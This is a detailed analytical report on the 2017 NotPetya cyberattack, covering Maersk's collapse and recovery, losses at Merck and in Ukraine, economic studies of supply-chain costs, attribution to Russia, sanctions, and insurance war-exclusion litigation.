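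NotPetya's infections were concentrated within particular companies. If 10,000 companies each lose one computer, they can replace it and carry on, but a company that loses 10,000 at once may also lose the servers its remaining computers depend on, including its domain controllers. McDonald and colleagues ran WannaCry and two other kinds of ransomware on a test domain controller, and found that its services kept running but stopped working properly as the ransomware encrypted their files. NotPetya could prevent the whole machine from starting. Victims also couldn't recover their data by paying the ransom, so they had to restore or rebuild almost everything.

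The program treated a domain controller much like a receptionist's laptop, and an analyst can't tell from its code what either was worth to its owner. A company's losses depended on which machines it lost, whether its backups survived and how long its staff could work without computers.

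## Victims' accounts of collapse and recovery

Maersk, the Danish company that owns close to a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, lost nearly all its Windows computers on 27 June 2017. Its experience is the best documented of any victim's. Andy Greenberg's WIRED article *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) relies on accounts from current and former employees, many of them anonymous. Several Maersk managers later described the attack at conferences. Idaho National Laboratory compiled its 2022 study from published material, so the study often repeats the managers' statements and can't confirm them independently.

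### From one server to the whole company

M.E.Doc entered Maersk's network when IT staff installed it on a single computer at the request of a finance executive in Odesa. According to the laboratory, this server downloaded the altered update on 22 June. Adam Banks, then Maersk's chief technology and information officer, said in a 2019 talk covered by Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* that the company was about to move the server to the cloud. He said that an administrator with rights over the whole Windows network logged in on 26 June, inventoried the machine and logged off, and that the first credentials NotPetya stole there the next day were that administrator's.

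Banks said that Maersk had patched its computers against EternalBlue. Other employees were less satisfied with the patching, and some told WIRED that a few servers still ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft had stopped supporting years before. With an administrator's login, NotPetya could infect even patched machines.

NotPetya infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers at Maersk within seven minutes, Banks said, and by then there were few machines left to infect. Idaho National Laboratory repeats the seven-minute figure and adds that Maersk's global systems were down by 10:21 UTC, about an hour after the attack began. Nobody has published the logs behind the seven-minute figure. The one-hour figure is easier to check, because NotPetya spent about an hour spreading before it restarted a computer. The attackers began sending it out at about 9:12 UTC, so computers infected in the first few minutes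 would have restarted between roughly 10:12 and 10:20, which is consistent with Maersk's systems being down by 10:21.

Maersk staff saw little until the spread was over. Palmer (2019), in *The key lesson Maersk learned from battling the NotPetya attack*, quotes Lewis Woodcock, the company's head of cybersecurity compliance, who remembered laptops restarting here and there. It didn't look like a cyberattack to him until he walked through the offices and saw rows of black screens. At the Copenhagen headquarters, employees ran down hallways telling colleagues to unplug their computers, and climbed over electronic gates that no longer opened. Disconnecting Maersk's global network took more than two hours and also cut off the desk phones.

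### Why 150 copies were no backup

Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, and each regularly copied its data to the others, so if one failed, any of the rest could replace it. This works well against faults that strike one machine at a time, such as a broken disk or an office fire. If each domain controller had a 1 percent chance of failing in a given week, independently of the others, the chance of all 150 failing in the same week would be 1 in 10 to the power of 300.

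Having many domain controllers doesn't protect a company if one cause can disable them all. Maersk's all ran Windows, were connected to the same network and accepted the same administrator's login. NotPetya could have infected another 150 in the same way, so a single copy of their data on a disconnected disk would have been safer than adding more.

Maersk's staff found backups of almost all the other servers, between three and seven days old, but none of a domain controller. Without one, they couldn't restore the accounts and permissions that the other servers depended on. After calling hundreds of administrators around the world, they found one undamaged domain controller in Ghana, according to WIRED. A power cut had taken it offline before NotPetya struck. Sending its several hundred gigabytes of data to England over the office's slow connection would have taken days, and nobody in the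 Ghana office had a British visa. So an employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague at the airport, who took it to London.

Maersk's managers said the server was in Lagos, Nigeria. Andy Powell, who became the company's head of information security in 2018 and is not the Powell who studied lateral movement, gave that location in Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*. Banks gave the same location in 2025, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO*, and said the company's jet had collected the drive. Greenberg's sources spoke to him within about a year of the attack, whereas Powell joined Maersk after it and Banks was looking back eight years. The evidence for Ghana is therefore somewhat stronger, and the handover in Nigeria could explain the confusion. In every version, a power cut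 saved the only copy. Banks estimated that this shortened the recovery by as much as four weeks.

### Ports without computers

Seventeen of Maersk's 76 port terminals had trouble with their gates or cranes. About 3,000 trucks a day come to the terminal in Elizabeth, New Jersey, where scanners read the containers' barcodes and a clerk speaks to each driver through an intercom. On 27 June the gate stopped working and the clerks went silent. Trucks backed up for miles, and the port authority closed the terminal for the rest of the day.

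The ships' computers were not infected, WIRED reports, but NotPetya had wiped the software that port terminals used to read the ships' cargo lists. Without the lists, workers didn't know what was in the containers or how to unload them. Idaho National Laboratory, however, writes that the malware also spread to shipboard computers used to communicate with ports. From a ship, a failed port terminal and a damaged onboard computer could have looked much the same, which may explain why the accounts differ.

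Maersk staff went back to paper, taping documents to containers. They took bookings through personal e-mail accounts, spreadsheets and WhatsApp, and one customer booked 500 containers over WhatsApp. They checked containers by hand and worried most about medicines that would spoil, according to The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. For four weeks, port authorities let Maersk move goods without customs clearance and file the paperwork later, which Banks credited to the company's openness about the attack. Banks said 95 percent of containers still arrived on time, though a freight forwarder told Greenberg that some of his containers were lost for three months.

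Banks said that Maersk's emergency plans covered individual assets, such as a port, and relied on the company still having some working technology.

### Ten days, two weeks or three months

Maersk ran its recovery from an office in Maidenhead, west of London, where up to 400 of its staff and 200 from the consultancy Deloitte worked around the clock. They locked away all the old equipment for fear of reinfection and bought new laptops from local shops. Microsoft found the key for one of Maersk's computers, but this took 22,000 hours of computing time, according to the podcaster Rhysider, who interviewed Greenberg. At that rate, decrypting 49,000 computers would have taken more than a billion hours.

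Maersk wiped and reinstalled its computers. It wanted to distribute a clean copy of Windows on USB sticks, but no shop had enough sticks. Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte sent the clean copy over their own networks to their offices around the world, where people copied it onto sticks for the nearest Maersk office. In Copenhagen, help-desk staff lined up computers 20 at a time on cafeteria tables.

How long Maersk took to recover depends on what counts as recovery. *World’s Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack* (Smith, 2017) reported on 3 July that Maersk said its systems were back online and that it could reopen its key applications that day. Many employees still had no computer. Restoring Active Directory, the Windows directory of users and permissions stored on domain controllers, took nine days. Idaho National Laboratory says restoring all global applications took 13 days.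 In Infosecurity Magazine's *Maersk’s Adam Banks Reflects on NotPetya Response and Recovery*, Banks said these applications took two weeks and the laptops four. Deloitte says the core systems took five weeks. Some staff in Maidenhead worked day and night for nearly two months. In 2025 Banks said the business took three months to recover fully.

| Stage at Maersk | Time | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
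| Spread through the network | 7 minutes | Banks and Andy Powell |
| Collapse of global systems | About 1 hour | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Disconnection of the network | More than 2 hours | WIRED |
| Full understanding of the malware | 3 days | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Return of main functions | 10 to 14 days | Maersk's chairman, the laboratory and Banks |

Disconnecting the network took at least 17 times as long as infecting it, so people could not have stopped the spread by hand. If someone had noticed the infection during the first hour, switching computers off could still have prevented NotPetya from encrypting the disks' indexes. Maersk needed three days to understand the attack completely, but it could act before then. Banks said Maersk established the cause within several hours, and Deloitte says it gave advice on preventing reinfection within hours of arriving.

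Accounts also differ on the numbers of machines and the cost. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave the earliest figures at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*.

| | Snabe, 2018 | Banks, 2019 | Banks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs | 45,000 installed | 49,000 laptops destroyed, 55,000 PCs infected | 65,000 user devices in the company |
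| Servers | 4,000 installed | 3,500 of 6,200 destroyed, 7,000 infected | 16,500 in the company |
| Applications | 2,500 installed | 1,200 inaccessible, about 1,000 destroyed | No figure |
| Cost | $250–300 million | $350 million | $700 million, excluding lost revenue |

Idaho National Laboratory uses Banks's figures from 2019. The figures differ partly because Snabe counted what Maersk installed and Banks counted what it lost. But NotPetya can't have infected 7,000 servers if the company had only 6,200.

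The 2025 figures deserve the least weight. The article that reports them puts 65 percent of Maersk's systems on its own premises and 45 percent in the cloud, a total of 110 percent. It also says everyone had left the Copenhagen office by 11 a.m. (9:00 UTC), before the attackers had begun sending NotPetya. Greenberg's sources remembered an executive sending Copenhagen staff home at around 3 p.m., which fits the server logs. Snabe said a phone call woke him in California at 4 a.m., which also fits, since that was 11:00 UTC, about 40 minutes after the collapse.

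### Merck, TNT and Ukraine

The best check on how fast NotPetya could spread comes from Merck, whose server in Ukraine looked for M.E.Doc updates automatically, as Maersk's did. *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), an opinion by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey in Merck's dispute with its insurers, repeats the figure of 10,000 infected machines in 90 seconds and adds that about 20,000 were infected within five minutes. That is about 111 machines a second at first, then about 48 a second. Banks's numbers for Maersk give nearly 150 a second over seven minutes. That is faster than Merck's rate but not vastly faster, and he may have counted too many servers.

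WIRED reports even shorter times from Ukraine. NotPetya took 45 seconds to bring down a large bank's network and 16 seconds to infect part of a major transit hub, according to Information Systems Security Partners (ISSP), a Kyiv company that monitored clients' networks. At Merck's initial rate, NotPetya would have infected 5,000 computers in 45 seconds and nearly 1,800 in 16, so both times are plausible for networks of those sizes. But "bring down" can only mean "infect" here, because infected computers kept running until NotPetya restarted them. ISSP sells protection against such attacks and has not published the records behind its figures.

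Merck said the attack took production facilities offline and disrupted its manufacturing, research and sales. For a time, it could not make some of its drugs. Joshua Corman, a security researcher at the Atlantic Council think tank, was astonished that a weakness in Ukrainian accounting software could affect the US supply of vaccines. TNT Express needed months to recover some of its data. NotPetya also reached hospitals in Pennsylvania.

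In Ukraine, many of the organisations people depended on failed on the same day. ISSP investigators found that about 90 percent of the computers at Oschadbank, the country's second-largest bank, were locked. Greenberg counted more than 22 banks, six power companies, two airports and at least four Kyiv hospitals among the victims, along with nearly every national government agency. One senior official estimated that NotPetya had wiped 10 percent of all computers in the country, but nobody has explained how he reached that figure. The postal service shut down, so people could not collect their pensions at its counters.

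The Ministry of Health fared better. Greenberg told Rhysider that its IT administrator, Pavlo Bondarenko, took its network offline early in the day, which probably spared it serious damage. On the way home, Bondarenko found that the metro no longer accepted contactless payment. He tried several dead cash machines before finding a working one with a long queue. The grocery shop couldn't take cards either, so he had to look for another cash machine. ISSP's founder, Oleh Derevianko, spent that afternoon telling executives to unplug everything, but many of their networks were already lost.

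### Would a divided network have confined the damage?

Network segmentation means dividing a network into parts and blocking most traffic between them. Fiebig (2019), in *Moving Fast and Breaking Things*, accepts that Maersk could hardly have kept out an attack that came through a trusted update, but argues that firewalls between its national offices would have limited the damage to Maersk Ukraine. Zhang, Ba and Li (2026), in *Cyberattacks in supply chains*, also blame the lack of segmentation.

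Some of Maersk's IT executives had warned of this risk in 2016 and proposed redesigning the company's network security. They named poor segmentation as the most serious weakness. Maersk approved the plan and budgeted for it, but the senior IT managers, whose bonuses did not depend on it, never carried it out.

Fiebig's claim holds if the firewalls would have blocked the ordinary file-sharing and remote-administration traffic that NotPetya used. Maersk managed most of its IT from England for 574 offices in 130 countries, so its administrators needed access to computers abroad. A firewall that let them through could also have let NotPetya through with their credentials. To confine the malware to Ukraine, Maersk would probably have needed both firewalls and separate administrator accounts for each country.

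Gavin Ashton, who worked in IT security at Maersk at the time according to Graham Cluley's *The inside story of the Maersk NotPetya ransomware attack*, came to a similar view. Sekurak's *Jak ransomware skutecznie przejął setki kontrolerów domen na świecie w jednej firmie* (2020) quotes him as writing that segmentation would have helped to "slow the spread", but that the basic failure was in how privileged access, meaning powerful accounts, was managed. Programs often ran with administrator rights just so that they would work, and several shared the same account. Ashton described pushing for tighter controls for two years before the attack, so he had a stake in this explanation, but it fits what is known about how NotPetya spread.

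Banks guessed that NotPetya would have reached only 400 to 500 machines, less than 1 percent of the 55,000, if administrators had received their rights only for a limited time and a specific task. He didn't say how he arrived at the number. Maersk later introduced such limits in many parts of the company, along with software that automatically disconnects a suspicious machine. When related malware called Bad Rabbit infected an employee's computer in Russia, it didn't spread to other machines. Banks thought the case was similar enough to NotPetya to be encouraging, but one infection isn't enough to tell whether the software, the limits on administrators or differences in the malware kept it from spreading.

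The domain controller in Ghana and the Ministry of Health escaped because they were completely disconnected. Maersk's mainframes and Linux servers stayed on the network and escaped because NotPetya attacked only Windows. None of these cases shows whether a firewall between offices that still have to work together would have stopped it. Segmentation would very likely have reduced the damage at Maersk, especially if combined with limits on administrators, but the evidence doesn't establish that it would have kept NotPetya inside Ukraine.

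### Whose accounts are missing

Maersk's managers had good reason to present the recovery as a success. Snabe called it a "heroic effort" and said the company now wanted to make cybersecurity a competitive advantage. Banks described Maersk as "not unusually weak" before the attack. Powell, who had no part in the earlier decisions, was more critical, saying in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* that Maersk's security had been relatively immature. Banks and Powell both praised the company's openness, but its executives had declined to comment officially for Greenberg's article.

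Retelling has changed details too. Dark Reading and The Daily Swig covered the same 2019 talk by Powell. One reported that NotPetya did most of the damage within seven minutes, the other that it crippled the network in seven minutes and did most of the damage within an hour. Banks lists speaking to NotPetya's creator among the things Maersk did in the first nine days. Rhysider had heard that the attackers told Maersk they hadn't expected NotPetya to spread so far. If true, this would bear on whether they intended the worldwide damage, but neither Banks nor Rhysider offers any evidence that the conversation took place or that the person was really one of the attackers.

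The companies that spoke publicly about the attack may also differ from those that didn't. Powell said that NotPetya hit two very large American companies harder than it hit Maersk, but he didn't name them or say how he knew. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Maersk CISO Outlines Lessons Learned From NotPetya Attack*, he said that many companies bigger than Maersk had suffered worse and been less open about it. Publicly traded companies had to tell shareholders about large losses, while private companies did not.

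Organisations that ran M.E.Doc and lost only a few computers had even less to report. Zhang and colleagues, who selected seven cases, including Maersk, from a list of 49 attacks, acknowledge that blocked attacks rarely become public. If a hundred companies with well-segmented networks each lost a dozen PCs on 27 June, few outsiders would know, yet those companies' experiences would be the best evidence on whether segmentation works.

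## Economic studies of the losses

NotPetya also caused losses at companies whose computers it never reached, because their suppliers had stopped delivering. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, three economists at the US Federal Reserve, tried to measure these financial losses in *Pirates without Borders* (2020). They revised the study in July 2021 and published it in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2023.

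### Two firms and two shipping lines

Profits rise and fall for many reasons, so a bad year in 2017 doesn't show that a company suffered from NotPetya. Crosignani and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar group that escaped. Their example is a pair of American medical-equipment makers of similar size. One ships with Maersk, which had a subsidiary in Ukraine, and the other ships with Evergreen Marine, which had one in Greece and escaped the attack.

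Suppose that A's yearly operating profit fell from 5.0 to 4.2 percent of its assets after the attack, while B's rose from 5.0 to 5.5 percent. The estimated effect on A is (4.2 − 5.0) − (5.5 − 5.0), or −1.3 percentage points. This calculation uses B's change to estimate how A's profit would have changed if Maersk had kept working, which is reasonable only if the two firms would otherwise have developed alike. The study found no sign that affected and unaffected firms were diverging between 2014 and 2016, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

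The economists searched stock-market filings and checked more than 4,500 news articles by hand to find the companies that NotPetya hit directly. They settled on eight large listed companies, then used a commercial database of business relationships to identify 233 of their customers and 320 of their suppliers. They compared each customer and supplier with firms in the same industry, country and size group, using accounts from 15,781 firms for 2014 to 2018.

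### What the eight companies reported

| Company | Reported cost | Share of its assets | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | 0.7% | Lost sales, manufacturing and repair |
| FedEx (TNT Express) | $400 million | 1.2% | Lost revenue and restoring systems |
| Maersk | $300 million | 0.4% | Lost revenue, restoring systems and other costs |
| Mondelez, food | $180 million | 0.3% | $84 million for investigation and repair, plus lost sales |
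| Reckitt Benckiser, consumer goods | $117 million | 0.5% | Halted production, shipping and invoicing |
| Nuance, dictation software | $92 million | 1.6% | $68 million in lost revenue, $24 million for repair |
| Beiersdorf, skin care | $43 million | 0.6% | Delayed sales and recovery costs |
| WPP, advertising | $15 million | 0.04% | Costs before insurance |
| Total | $1.8 billion | 0.5% | |

WPP lost far less for its size than the others. Crosignani and colleagues attribute this to its systems not being fully integrated. That fits the argument that a divided network would have limited the damage at Maersk, but one company isn't much evidence, and WPP may have been lucky in other ways.

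An October 2020 draft by Crosignani and colleagues also listed the French building-materials company Saint-Gobain, at $387 million, and the law firm DLA Piper, at more than $2 million. DLA Piper paid for about 15,000 hours of overtime in the first three weeks. The economists later dropped both companies because the database lacked the necessary information on the companies' customers and suppliers.

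The reported costs don't all measure the same thing. Lost sales overstate lost profit, because a company that makes fewer goods also buys fewer materials. Beiersdorf's figure seems to consist largely of €35 million in sales that moved from one quarter to the next, which the company may not have lost. Merck's figure may be too low, because the company claimed $1.3 billion from its insurers (Cetina, 2021, *Discussion of “Pirates without Borders” & the Cyber Resilience of Banks*). Using that amount would raise the total for the eight companies to about $2.4 billion.

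### How far the losses travelled

After the attack, customers of the eight companies earned 1.3 percentage points less operating profit, as a share of their assets, than similar firms. The typical firm in the sample earned about 5 percent, so the customers lost roughly a quarter of normal profit. Crosignani and colleagues put the total at $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies had reported.

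The study found no significant effect on the eight companies' suppliers. A company selling cardboard to Merck, for example, could still deliver it or sell it to someone else. The effect on customers' own customers was also indistinguishable from zero, and here the estimate is precise enough to make an average loss of more than about 0.4 points unlikely. The damage apparently reached the companies' direct customers and faded beyond them.

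The effects of an attack on a different kind of supplier spread further. Kotidis and Schreft (2025), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, studied an attack that forced a technology provider to banks offline for several days. Banks that didn't use the provider ran short of money because payments from its customers didn't arrive, and they had to borrow or draw on reserves. Emergency plans at the provider and the banks cut the effect on payments by more than half. How far a failure spreads therefore depends on what the supplier provides and how quickly its customers can manage without it.

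Customers' losses from NotPetya seem to have depended heavily on how many alternative suppliers they had. Customers with one to four suppliers in the same industry as the company that was hit lost 2.9 points of profit, while those with five or more showed no measurable loss. A manufacturer that already books space with several shipping lines can move its containers to another line, while one that relies on Maersk alone must first find a carrier with room.

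Customers also lost more when a supplier's products were hard to replace. The economists classed products as hard to replace, or "highly specific", if the supplier spent an above-median share of its sales on research. Customers of these suppliers lost 1.7 points. The estimated loss for other customers was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The finding of no measurable loss among customers with five or more suppliers doesn't rule out a moderate loss, because the estimate is consistent with anything from a loss of about 1.6 points to a gain of about 2. The economists also couldn't see how much each customer bought from each supplier. A company with ten suppliers may have lost less because it bought less from the one that failed, rather than because it switched to the others.

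### Borrowing through the interruption

Customers still had to pay wages and rent while their deliveries were late. They ran down cash and other assets they could quickly turn into cash, and their long-term debt rose by about one percentage point as a share of assets. Many also used credit lines, which let a company borrow from a bank when it needs to, up to a limit agreed in advance.

Confidential data from 37 large banks in the United States covered 85 of the affected customers. The banks did not promise these companies more credit, but the companies used 4.5 to 8.4 percentage points more of the credit they already had. The banks judged the companies riskier and charged them higher interest, though the companies paid on time as often as other firms. The study found no cuts in employment or investment.

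Cetina doubted that six quarters of data were enough to conclude that the banks had lost nothing. Small banks, which the data omit, might also have granted new loans. It also helped that the attack came during an economic expansion, when credit was easy to get. In Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), the three economists noted that NotPetya had not hit banks and that the outcome could have been worse if it had. NotPetya did not hit the American lenders they studied, but it did hit Ukraine's banks, so a Ukrainian company could have lost its computers and access to its bank on the same afternoon.

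Customers' choice of suppliers changed for longer. In the six months after the attack, affected customers formed 13 to 15 percent more new supplier relationships in the relevant industry than comparable firms did. They began dropping the suppliers that had been hit only in 2018, presumably because they wanted replacements in place first. The new suppliers had stronger cybersecurity, according to the abstract of Crosignani and colleagues' journal version.

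### How reliable are the estimates?

The estimated 1.3-point loss is imprecise, with a range of about 0.1 to 2.5 points. The sample contains 233 customers, but they depended on only eight companies that NotPetya hit. If FedEx's customers had a poor 2018 for some unrelated reason, part of the resulting loss could be mistaken for damage from NotPetya.

Gofman (2020), a finance scholar at the University of Rochester, raised this problem of shared suppliers when he discussed the October draft at a conference. He also wanted a more closely matched comparison group, and objected that the study measured the effects of a several-week interruption over two years, during which other events could have affected the same firms.

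The July 2021 revision deals with some of this. When the economists compared affected customers only with firms that bought from the same kinds of suppliers, the estimated loss stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 points. They also recalculated the margin of error to allow for links between firms with suppliers in the same industry. Their preferred estimate then fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, though three of the four alternative versions still met it. The time period remains a weakness, because the study's annual figures for 2017 include almost six months before the attack. In October 2021 Cetina was still asking when the losses had peaked and when they had ended.

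Some omissions would make the estimate too low. Customers of private companies that kept quiet about the attack may be in the comparison group, where their losses would hide part of the effect. Gofman added that Maersk had reimbursed many of its customers, which would have raised those customers' reported profits. But competition could make the estimate too high. If hospitals that couldn't get equipment from firm A bought it from firm B, B's extra profit would widen the gap between the two firms, and the method would count the same lost sale twice.

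The step from 1.3 points to $7.3 billion is the weakest part of the study. The economists say they combined the estimate with the number of customers, their average assets and their average profitability. Based on the same summary statistics, the affected customers had about $9.1 trillion in assets and made about $558 billion a year in operating profit. The economists seem to have applied the percentage to the wrong quantity, because $7.3 billion is 1.3 percent of that profit, while they had estimated a loss of 1.3 percent of assets. That would be about $118 billion a year.

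The larger sum isn't believable either. The estimate is an average that gives a small manufacturer the same weight as a giant one, although the largest quarter of the customers held about 80 percent of the assets. Those companies had $136 billion each on average, so a loss of 1.3 percent, the average estimate, would be nearly $1.8 billion a year. It is hard to see how a company would lose that much because a shipping line or advertising agency had stopped working for a few weeks. Even 1.3 percent looks high, since the eight companies that were hit reported losses of 0.5 percent of their assets.

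The dollar figure has also changed with each version. The first estimate, from July 2020, was $15 billion, as reported in Roland (2020), *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*. The October draft gave $10 billion and the 2021 revision $7.3 billion. The journal abstract keeps the four-to-one ratio. The study gives reasonable evidence that customers lost money and that those with few alternatives lost the most, but neither the $7.3 billion nor the ratio is a reliable measure of how much they lost.

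### The $10 billion total

The best-known figure for NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion. Liberty Street Economics repeats it without citing a source. The figure comes from Greenberg's 2018 WIRED article, which attributes it to a White House assessment confirmed by Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack. The article lists losses at six companies that add up to about $2.3 billion, but does not explain the other $7.7 billion. The White House did not publish the assessment.

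The White House made its $10 billion estimate about two years before the New York Fed study existed, and the study leaves out every company in Ukraine. The study therefore doesn't confirm the White House total, although its losses of $7.3 billion for customers and $1.8 billion for the companies themselves add up to a similar $9.1 billion. The October draft doesn't support the total either, because its $10 billion was for customers alone and matches the White House figure only by coincidence.

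Loss estimates for Ukraine are much less reliable, although it had the most victims. A case study from Columbia University's school of international affairs (SIPA, 2022) notes that the victims included small family businesses, which rarely publish accounts. The Cleveland Fed's *Stress, Contagion, and Transmission* (2021) adds that the New York Fed study leaves out hospitals, banks and power companies, so counting only supply-chain losses probably understates the harm.

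The available Ukrainian figures give the number of organisations and computers affected, but not the financial losses. If each of the roughly 2,000 companies in the police count lost $50,000, the total would be $100 million, and at $500,000 each it would be $1 billion. Nobody has published the data needed to choose between such figures.

Ukraine's national accounts make the highest figures unlikely. The economy produced about $112 billion in 2017, so the unexplained $7.7 billion would have equalled about 7 percent of a year's output if all of it had been lost in Ukraine. Yet the economy grew by more than 2 percent that year. Output figures miss some of the damage, such as destroyed records, and spending on replacement computers can raise them, but a loss of production anywhere near 7 percent would have shown up in them. Either much of the $7.7 billion fell on companies elsewhere that never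 reported it, or the White House total is too high.

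## Government, court and insurance records

Ukrainian police seized M.E.Doc's servers a week after NotPetya. The other official responses took much longer, and the last lawsuit ended in 2024. These measures could compensate victims, deter further attacks or prevent another attack through the same kind of update channel, but they served some of these purposes better than others.

| Date | Measure | Time after the attack |
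|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2017 | Police seize M.E.Doc's servers | 7 days |
| 15 February 2018 | Britain and the US blame the Russian military | 7½ months |
| 15 March 2018 | US announces sanctions | 8½ months |
| 30 July 2020 | EU announces sanctions | 3 years, 1 month |
| 15 October 2020 | US grand jury charges six Russian officers | 3 years, 3 months |
| 27 October 2022 | Mondelez and its insurer announce a settlement | 5 years, 4 months |
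| 1 May 2023 | Appeals court rules for Merck against its insurers | 5 years, 10 months |
| 23 January 2024 | New Jersey's Supreme Court closes Merck's case after a settlement | 6 years, 7 months |

### The case against Russia

The White House blamed Russia for NotPetya a few hours after Britain did, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. From that assessment and "the broader context", the British government judged that the Kremlin was responsible too. Neither government published the intelligence behind its conclusions.

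TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018) reports that Russia's embassy in London said the accusation was "not backed by any evidence". The embassy added that Russia had proposed talks between experts in December 2017, and that Britain would have accepted if it had concrete evidence. Declining the talks doesn't show that Britain lacked evidence, because governments often keep intelligence secret to protect how they obtained it. But the embassy was right that the British statement gave outsiders nothing to check.

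Russia also pointed out that NotPetya had infected Russian computers, according to Fortune (2018). The Russian victims included the oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz. This is weak evidence of Russia's innocence, because the attackers could not control where companies' private network links led.

On 15 October 2020, a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The U.S. Department of Justice accuses four of them, Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin, of developing parts of NotPetya. It accuses the other two of working on different operations, but all six face the same seven counts, including conspiracy. The indictment remains an accusation, since a grand jury normally hears only the prosecutors' side and decides whether there is enough evidence to bring charges.

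None of the six is publicly known to have been arrested or tried. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, so American prosecutors would have to wait for one of the men to travel abroad. In April 2022 the US State Department offered up to $10 million for information about them.

In Merck's civil case against its insurers, the insurers' consultant, Kroll, concluded "with high confidence" that people working for Russia were very likely behind NotPetya. Merck contested this, and the judges decided the case without settling who was right. Russian responsibility is still very likely, because ESET's technical evidence supports the conclusion that several governments reached. But those governments may have relied on some of the same intelligence, and no court has tested it.

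### Sanctions with little left to freeze

In February 2018 the White House promised "international consequences". Asked what these would be, an official said, "We are not going to forecast our moves," according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018).

A month later the US Treasury put 5 organisations and 19 people under sanctions, which block their property in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with them. Most were listed for interfering in the 2016 election. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior National Security Officials on Treasury Sanctions* (2018), officials connected the GRU's listing with NotPetya but acknowledged that the GRU was already under sanctions; the new listing was under a second law. A journalist asked what property Russian intelligence services had in the United States, and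 the officials declined to answer. The additional penalty for NotPetya was therefore probably small.

The officials condemned Russia's military aggression in Ukraine, and also said that malware spreading "recklessly without bounds" was unacceptable whatever the reason for its use. An attacker could comply with this rule by keeping the damage inside the target country, so the rule would not have protected Ukraine from a contained attack.

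The Council of the European Union imposed the EU's first sanctions for cyberattacks on 30 July 2020. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1127* (2020) lists six people and three organisations, but only Unit 74455 is listed for NotPetya. The four Russian individuals are listed for trying to break into the network of the international chemical weapons watchdog, and the two Chinese individuals for an unrelated spying campaign.

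EEAS's *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks*, from the EU's diplomatic service, lists the penalties as a travel ban, an asset freeze and a ban on sending money to those listed. A travel ban does little to a military unit, and the EU did not identify any of the unit's money in Europe, so sanctioning the unit for NotPetya differed little in practice from shaming it. CCDCOE's *Si vis cyber pacem, para sanctiones*, from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, nevertheless describes a shift from naming and shaming to a "braver commitment", which may be true of the EU's policy as a whole.

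### Was NotPetya an act of war?

Merck and Mondelez claimed their NotPetya losses under property insurance, the kind companies buy against fires and floods. Merck had 26 "all risks" policies, which covered damage from any cause they did not specifically exclude, and covered the corruption of data and software as physical damage. Together, the policies provided up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion, according to the law firm K&L Gates (2023).

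Most of Merck's insurers refused to pay in August 2018. They relied on a war exclusion, a clause that removes coverage for war damage. Insurers have used such clauses since the eighteenth century because they can't calculate a premium for a war. Merck's policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents.

The insurers conceded that NotPetya might not be "warlike" but argued that it was "hostile". They said that "hostile" in its broadest sense covers any act that shows ill will or a desire to harm, and that Russia had committed such an act. The clause also applied in peacetime, which helped their case. They could have pointed to the purpose of war exclusions too, because NotPetya struck many insured companies on the same day, as a war can.

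The trial judge ruled for Merck on 6 December 2021. He reasoned that insurers had known for years that governments carried out cyberattacks but had left the exclusion's old wording almost unchanged, so Merck could expect it to cover only traditional warfare.

On 1 May 2023 the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division upheld the decision. In New Jersey an insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, and courts read exclusions narrowly, so the judges rejected the broadest dictionary meaning of "hostile". They read the phrase as requiring military action. They found no earlier case where a court had applied such an exclusion outside a war or concerted military operation.

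In one of the older cases, a parachute flare dropped from an aircraft during the Vietnam War burned down a milk plant near Saigon, and the exclusion applied because the flare was part of a military operation. In another, two cargo ships collided while sailing in a wartime convoy. The court did not treat this as a war loss, because bad navigation caused the collision and the ships were on commercial voyages. The New Jersey judges compared NotPetya to the collision because its target was an accounting software provider.

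The weakest part of their reasoning is their description of the attack as "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective". The American and British governments had said that Russia's military carried it out, while Russia was waging an armed conflict against Ukraine. If those governments were right, NotPetya was more like the flare, because both came from a military operation and reached civilian property.

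The rule that courts should read exclusions narrowly supports the result better. A drug company buying property insurance would hardly expect "hostile or warlike action" to include an altered update to its tax software, and the insurers could have added the word "cyberattack". Four law professors and former government lawyers supported Merck for a different reason, arguing that "war" and "hostilities" had long meant armed force between states and that the US government had been careful not to apply these terms to malicious cyber activity.

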